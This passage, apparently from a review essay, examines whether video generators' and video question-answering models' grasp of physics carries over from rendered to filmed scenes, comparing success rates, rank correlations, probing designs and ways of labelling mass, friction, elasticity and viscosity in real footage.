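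For comparison, Begiristain and colleagues filmed re-enactments of the three events with three objects. Seven open generators each continued these scenes from a single frame, producing 45 clips per generator and 315 in total. The researchers conclude that the gap between rendered and filmed scenes is small, because the scores stay in similar ranges and the failures look alike. However, their results can also be interpreted as showing a larger gap.

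| Generator | Success, rendered | Success, filmed | Plausibility, rendered | Plausibility, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 36% | 16% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Wan 2.2 | 20% | 7% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 19% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos2.5-2B | 12% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 6% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MAGI-1 | 2% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 2% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.43 |

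Every generator succeeded less than half as often on the filmed scenes as on the rendered ones. At the rendered rates, about 44 of the 315 clips would have succeeded, while the filmed percentages correspond to 17. The scores for shape and appearance rose for all seven generators, so the ranges look similar partly because these scores and the success rates changed in opposite directions.

Only Wan 2.2 and Cosmos3-Super swapped places in the ranking of generators by success, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96. The rendered clips could have been relied on to choose a generator, but they would have been badly misleading about how often it fails.

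Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The plausibility score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of wrong answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the clip, so a single wrong answer lowers it from 1 to 0.5. A question-answering model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answers the questions. Mak and colleagues found that such models can respond differently to rendered and filmed pictures, so Qwen3-VL-32B may have scored the two sets of clips differently. Begiristain and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings, but only on 540 clips from the main benchmark. Human ratings of the filmed clips would show how much of the drop comes from the scoring.

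The filmed re-enactments also differed from the renderings in their room, objects and camera positions. Within the rendered set, changing the room or viewpoint usually altered a clip's quality more than changing the random seed did, so some of the loss might also have appeared in another rendered room. MPI3D avoids this problem because its renderings copy the rig that was filmed.

### Seventeen models on two benchmarks

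*SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares model rankings on simulated and real videos without filming anything. Its benchmark has 4,000 questions, each about two to four simulated clips. For example, a model might have to put shuffled clips in order or pick which of two clips contains more collisions. Seventeen open question-answering models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, answered these questions and those in MVU-Eval, a benchmark of real videos.

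The models' average scores on the simulated clips had rank correlations of 0.86 with their scores on MVU-Eval's temporal reasoning task and 0.92 with their scores on its comparison task. After Ghazanfari and colleagues accounted for model size, the correlations were still 0.78 and 0.87. But the two benchmarks use different scenes and questions, so a general ability to understand video could explain the correlations. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the models solve both benchmarks by the same means.

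The average also hides poor results on the task that depends most directly on a dynamic parameter. In this task, a model is shown two clips of colliding objects and has to pick the object that reaches the highest speed. The 17 models scored between 17% and 30%, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average of any model tested, 64.5%, but scored 20% on this task. A majority vote of four people scored 68%.

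On the speed task alone, the 17 models' published scores have rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.20 with their scores on the two MVU-Eval tasks. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The close agreement in ranking must therefore come from the other seven tasks, so it is not evidence that a simulated speed test would rank models the same way a filmed one would.

Ghazanfari and colleagues call their benchmark a "unit test" and argue that a model that fails on clear simulated objects will inevitably fail on noisy footage. Kundu, Gupta and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument in *PhySimCode* (2026). The best of the ten models in their main test got only 7.7% of the physical parameters behind simulated clips right, which meant naming the parameter and estimating its value to within 20%. Because the clips have no clutter or camera noise, they argue,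 the models must be at fault.

GPT-5's results on the hanging cardboard show that a model that fails on simulated clips does not "inevitably" fail on filmed ones. It scored 35% on the simulated clips, not far above guessing, and 70% on the filmed ones. A clean rendering removes some difficulties, but its style can be unfamiliar to the model. Failure on simulated clips is still a reason to expect trouble on film, but a weaker one when the model has seen few pictures in that style.

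### The same answer from different layers

All the 2026 comparisons described so far concern outputs. A network could give identical answers for a rendered scene and its filmed copy while using information from different layers. For example, it might follow a rendered basketball's sharp edge from frame to frame, but recognise a filmed basketball and rely on how basketballs usually bounce. Both methods can produce the right prediction, but a probe for speed fitted on the rendered clips would work only for the first.

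The reverse can also happen. A layer might encode speed identically in both versions while the network's answers about filmed clips get worse, because a later layer fails to separate the ball from its shadow. A researcher who looked only at the answers might then conclude that nothing carries over. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to fit a probe for each layer on the rendered clips and apply it to filmed clips with known parameters.

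### Getting parameters out of real footage

The most direct way to know a filmed scene's parameters is to control or log them during filming. MPI3D's motors put the arm at a chosen angle, and the car in the Comma.ai videos logged its own steering. This works only for quantities chosen before filming.

Researchers can also track an object through a finished clip, which gives its path in pixels. They can convert pixels to metres using either something of known size or the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For example, if the image of a falling ball accelerates at 4,905 pixels per second squared, a metre corresponds to 500 pixels at the ball's distance. The ball has to fall parallel to the image plane and slowly enough for air resistance not to matter.

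Physical laws can also replace labels when no true value exists, as in a generated clip. The benchmark *Morpheus*, by Zhang, Cherniavskii, Tragoudaras and colleagues (2025), contains 130 videos of real experiments chosen with conservation laws in mind. According to Begiristain and colleagues, it scores generated clips by whether the motion satisfies the relevant equations and constraints. For example, one can calculate v²/2 + gh from a thrown ball's speed v and height h in every frame. Without air resistance this sum should stay constant, so a change would reveal a violation even if the ball's mass is unknown.

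The mass drops out of that sum, so energy can be checked without knowing it. This also makes mass hard to label, because a heavy ball and a light one fall along the same path. A collision gives only the ratio of the two masses. If one ball slows from 3 to 1 m/s when it hits a resting ball, and the second ball leaves at 4 m/s, then by conservation of momentum the first ball is twice as heavy, though balls of 2 kg and 1 kg would produce the same video as balls of 200 g and 100 g.

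Stiffness has a similar problem. A weight on a spring bounces at a rate that depends on stiffness divided by mass, so doubling both leaves the motion looking the same. Hard objects also deform too little and too briefly for an ordinary camera to record. Mass and stiffness are already known for simulated objects, but someone has to weigh and press on filmed objects to measure them.

### Readouts fitted on simulated clips and tested on film

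*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* describes such a test for elasticity, viscosity and friction, with readouts trained only on the simulated clips.

For elasticity, the researchers took videos of bouncing balls from YouTube and marked the heights by hand. They calculated elasticity as √(bounce height / drop height), so a ball that falls 1 m and rises 64 cm has an elasticity of 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so they didn't need to know the heights in metres. For friction, they dragged five objects over six surfaces with a spring balance and divided the pulling force by the object's weight. For viscosity, they poured liquids ranging from coffee to maple syrup through the same funnel at a fixed height and looked up the values in reference tables. These labels are rougher than a simulator's because, for example, a syrup's viscosity depends on its temperature.

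They read the properties from V-JEPA 2 and from DynamiCrafter, a video diffusion model, keeping both networks' weights fixed. The readout resembles the attentive probe of Punzo and colleagues. It computes

p = Σᵢ softmax(q·rᵢ) rᵢ

where rᵢ holds the activations of one token and q is a learned vector that determines which tokens count most. A small network then predicts the property. The simulated test clips come in two sets, one like the training clips and one with changes such as new lighting and viewpoints. This makes it possible to separate the effect of a new rendered setting from that of real footage.

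For comparison, the researchers built a method for each property that uses hand-picked visual cues. The friction method tracks the corners of a sliding object, converts the object's path to a view from above, and fits a parabola to get the deceleration. The encoder and the generator performed about equally well overall, and both did worse than these methods. Question-answering models did worse still, though better prompts helped. The clips therefore contain more information about the properties than the readouts recovered from either network.

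The design doesn't show which layers hold that information. For DynamiCrafter, the readout combines activations from all layers. Training also adjusts the generator's text input, so the activations are no longer quite those of the original model. The friction labels come from at most 30 pairs of object and surface, so the 100 filmed clips are less varied than their number suggests.

A direct test of the layers would fit a separate linear probe to each one on the simulated clips, then apply it unchanged to the filmed clips. Recalibrating each probe on a few filmed clips would then show whether its errors were only errors of scale. To study speed, a rig like MPI3D's could move its object at set velocities while a renderer reproduced each run, so that the filmed and rendered clips differed only in appearance.
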